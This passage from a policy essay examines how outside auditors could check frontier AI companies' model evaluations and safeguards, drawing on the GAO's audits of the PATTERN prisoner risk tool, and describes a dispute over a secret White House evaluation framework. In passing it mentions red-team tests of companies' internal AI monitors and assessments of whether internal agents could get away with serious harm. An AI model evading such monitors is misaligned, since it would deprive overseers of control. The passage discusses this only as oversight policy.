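METR may be right that companies are more open with a reviewer who cannot punish them. But a voluntary system is most likely to fail when the risk is high, because a bad review would then harm the company most. The company could refuse access, give the evaluator less time or choose someone less demanding. A legal duty to undergo evaluation would limit this only if the company could not freely choose its auditor. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fee charged to all large developers, so that no auditor would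 lose income by offending a company it reviews.

Auditors who are independent of a developer can still be biased toward or against it. They may hope to work for the companies later, or come to share their assumptions. A government that distrusts a particular company could also choose an auditor who shares its suspicions.

The shortage of auditors is a more immediate problem. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Relying on one nonprofit for so much of this work makes the results easier to compare, but a mistake in its methods could affect its assessments of all five companies. Relying on PATTERN's consultants after they rebuilt the tool carried the same risk on a smaller scale.

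Accreditation could worsen the shortage at first by excluding capable people who lack the right certificate. It also requires some agreement on what competent testing looks like. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring how much an AI system helps people carry out a task, and these practices could become part of a standard for competent testing.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, at least for a check of existing transcripts. It would matter more for small companies, but the state laws already exempt most of them. Repeated audits could also delay releases. To limit the delay, an auditor could check the grading code for a standard test once, and then examine only changes to that code and a sample of new transcripts.

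### Checking what happens after the test

GAO found that a correct PATTERN score did not guarantee that BOP applied a person's time credits. Similarly, an AI company could test a model correctly, find a dangerous ability, and then promise safeguards that do not work or do not cover every use of the model.

Some outside testers examine part of this step. AISI looks for ways around the safeguards on released models. In July 2026 it also described attacking the monitors that AI companies use to watch the models they run internally, to see whether harmful behaviour could get past them. METR has done similar work on Anthropic's internal monitoring, and the risk assessment METR recommends covers whether a company's internal agents could get away with serious harm.

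These exercises test whether a safeguard works against an attack. An auditor would also need to check whether the company had switched it on everywhere it promised to. Suppose a company commits to screening every request for help with biological weapons, but a configuration mistake lets 2 percent of all requests skip the filter. Attacks on the filter might never reveal this, since most would meet a working filter. A random sample of 150 requests from the company's records would include at least one unscreened request about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

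No outside body seems to check evaluations of frontier models routinely. California's Attorney General can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the law does not provide for regular inspections, so the state may have to rely on whistleblowers and reported incidents to learn of a breach. The European Commission can ask for information and investigate. Neither arrangement matches GAO's case-by-case audit of time credits.

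### The secret framework and the published points table

The June 2026 executive order created another check on frontier models, but outsiders cannot tell what it involves. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the voluntary framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the framework at the White House. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* added that officials planned a public event to promote the framework, though they would not publish it.

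The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued that the government was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers got access, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

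In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records are the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of the executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" who could use a model before its release. The government said it could not reasonably separate out any part for publication, and that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

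The security argument is a serious one. Publishing a precise threshold for cyber capabilities could show adversaries what the government considers dangerous, and perhaps what it cannot detect. Attackers would learn from a list of trusted partners which organisations to break into to reach a powerful unreleased model. The government also said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, and companies might share less if they expected such information to become public.

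These reasons are strongest for the partner lists and test details. They are less convincing for rules on how long a review may take, which officials may decide, or how a company can challenge the decision. Outsiders can't tell how much of the seven pages covers such rules. A judge could read the pages privately and decide whether the government can release some parts.

The Justice Department faced a much smaller security risk with PATTERN. A prisoner who knows the scoring can use it to plan his courses, which is partly what Congress wanted. The Department published the items, their points and the cut points between risk levels, and later the results by race, but it withheld the individual records. Outsiders could therefore work out which risk levels a person can reach, but they could not find the coding errors.

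The government could divide its AI framework similarly, publishing the definitions, procedures and general thresholds while keeping the test tasks and partner names secret. Outside reviewers with security clearances could then examine the secret files and report publicly whether officials had followed the published rules. Publication might also have drawn attention to the undefined term "state-of-the-art" before companies had to decide whether their models were covered. In the same way, public comments led the Justice Department to revise PATTERN before BOP began scoring prisoners with it.
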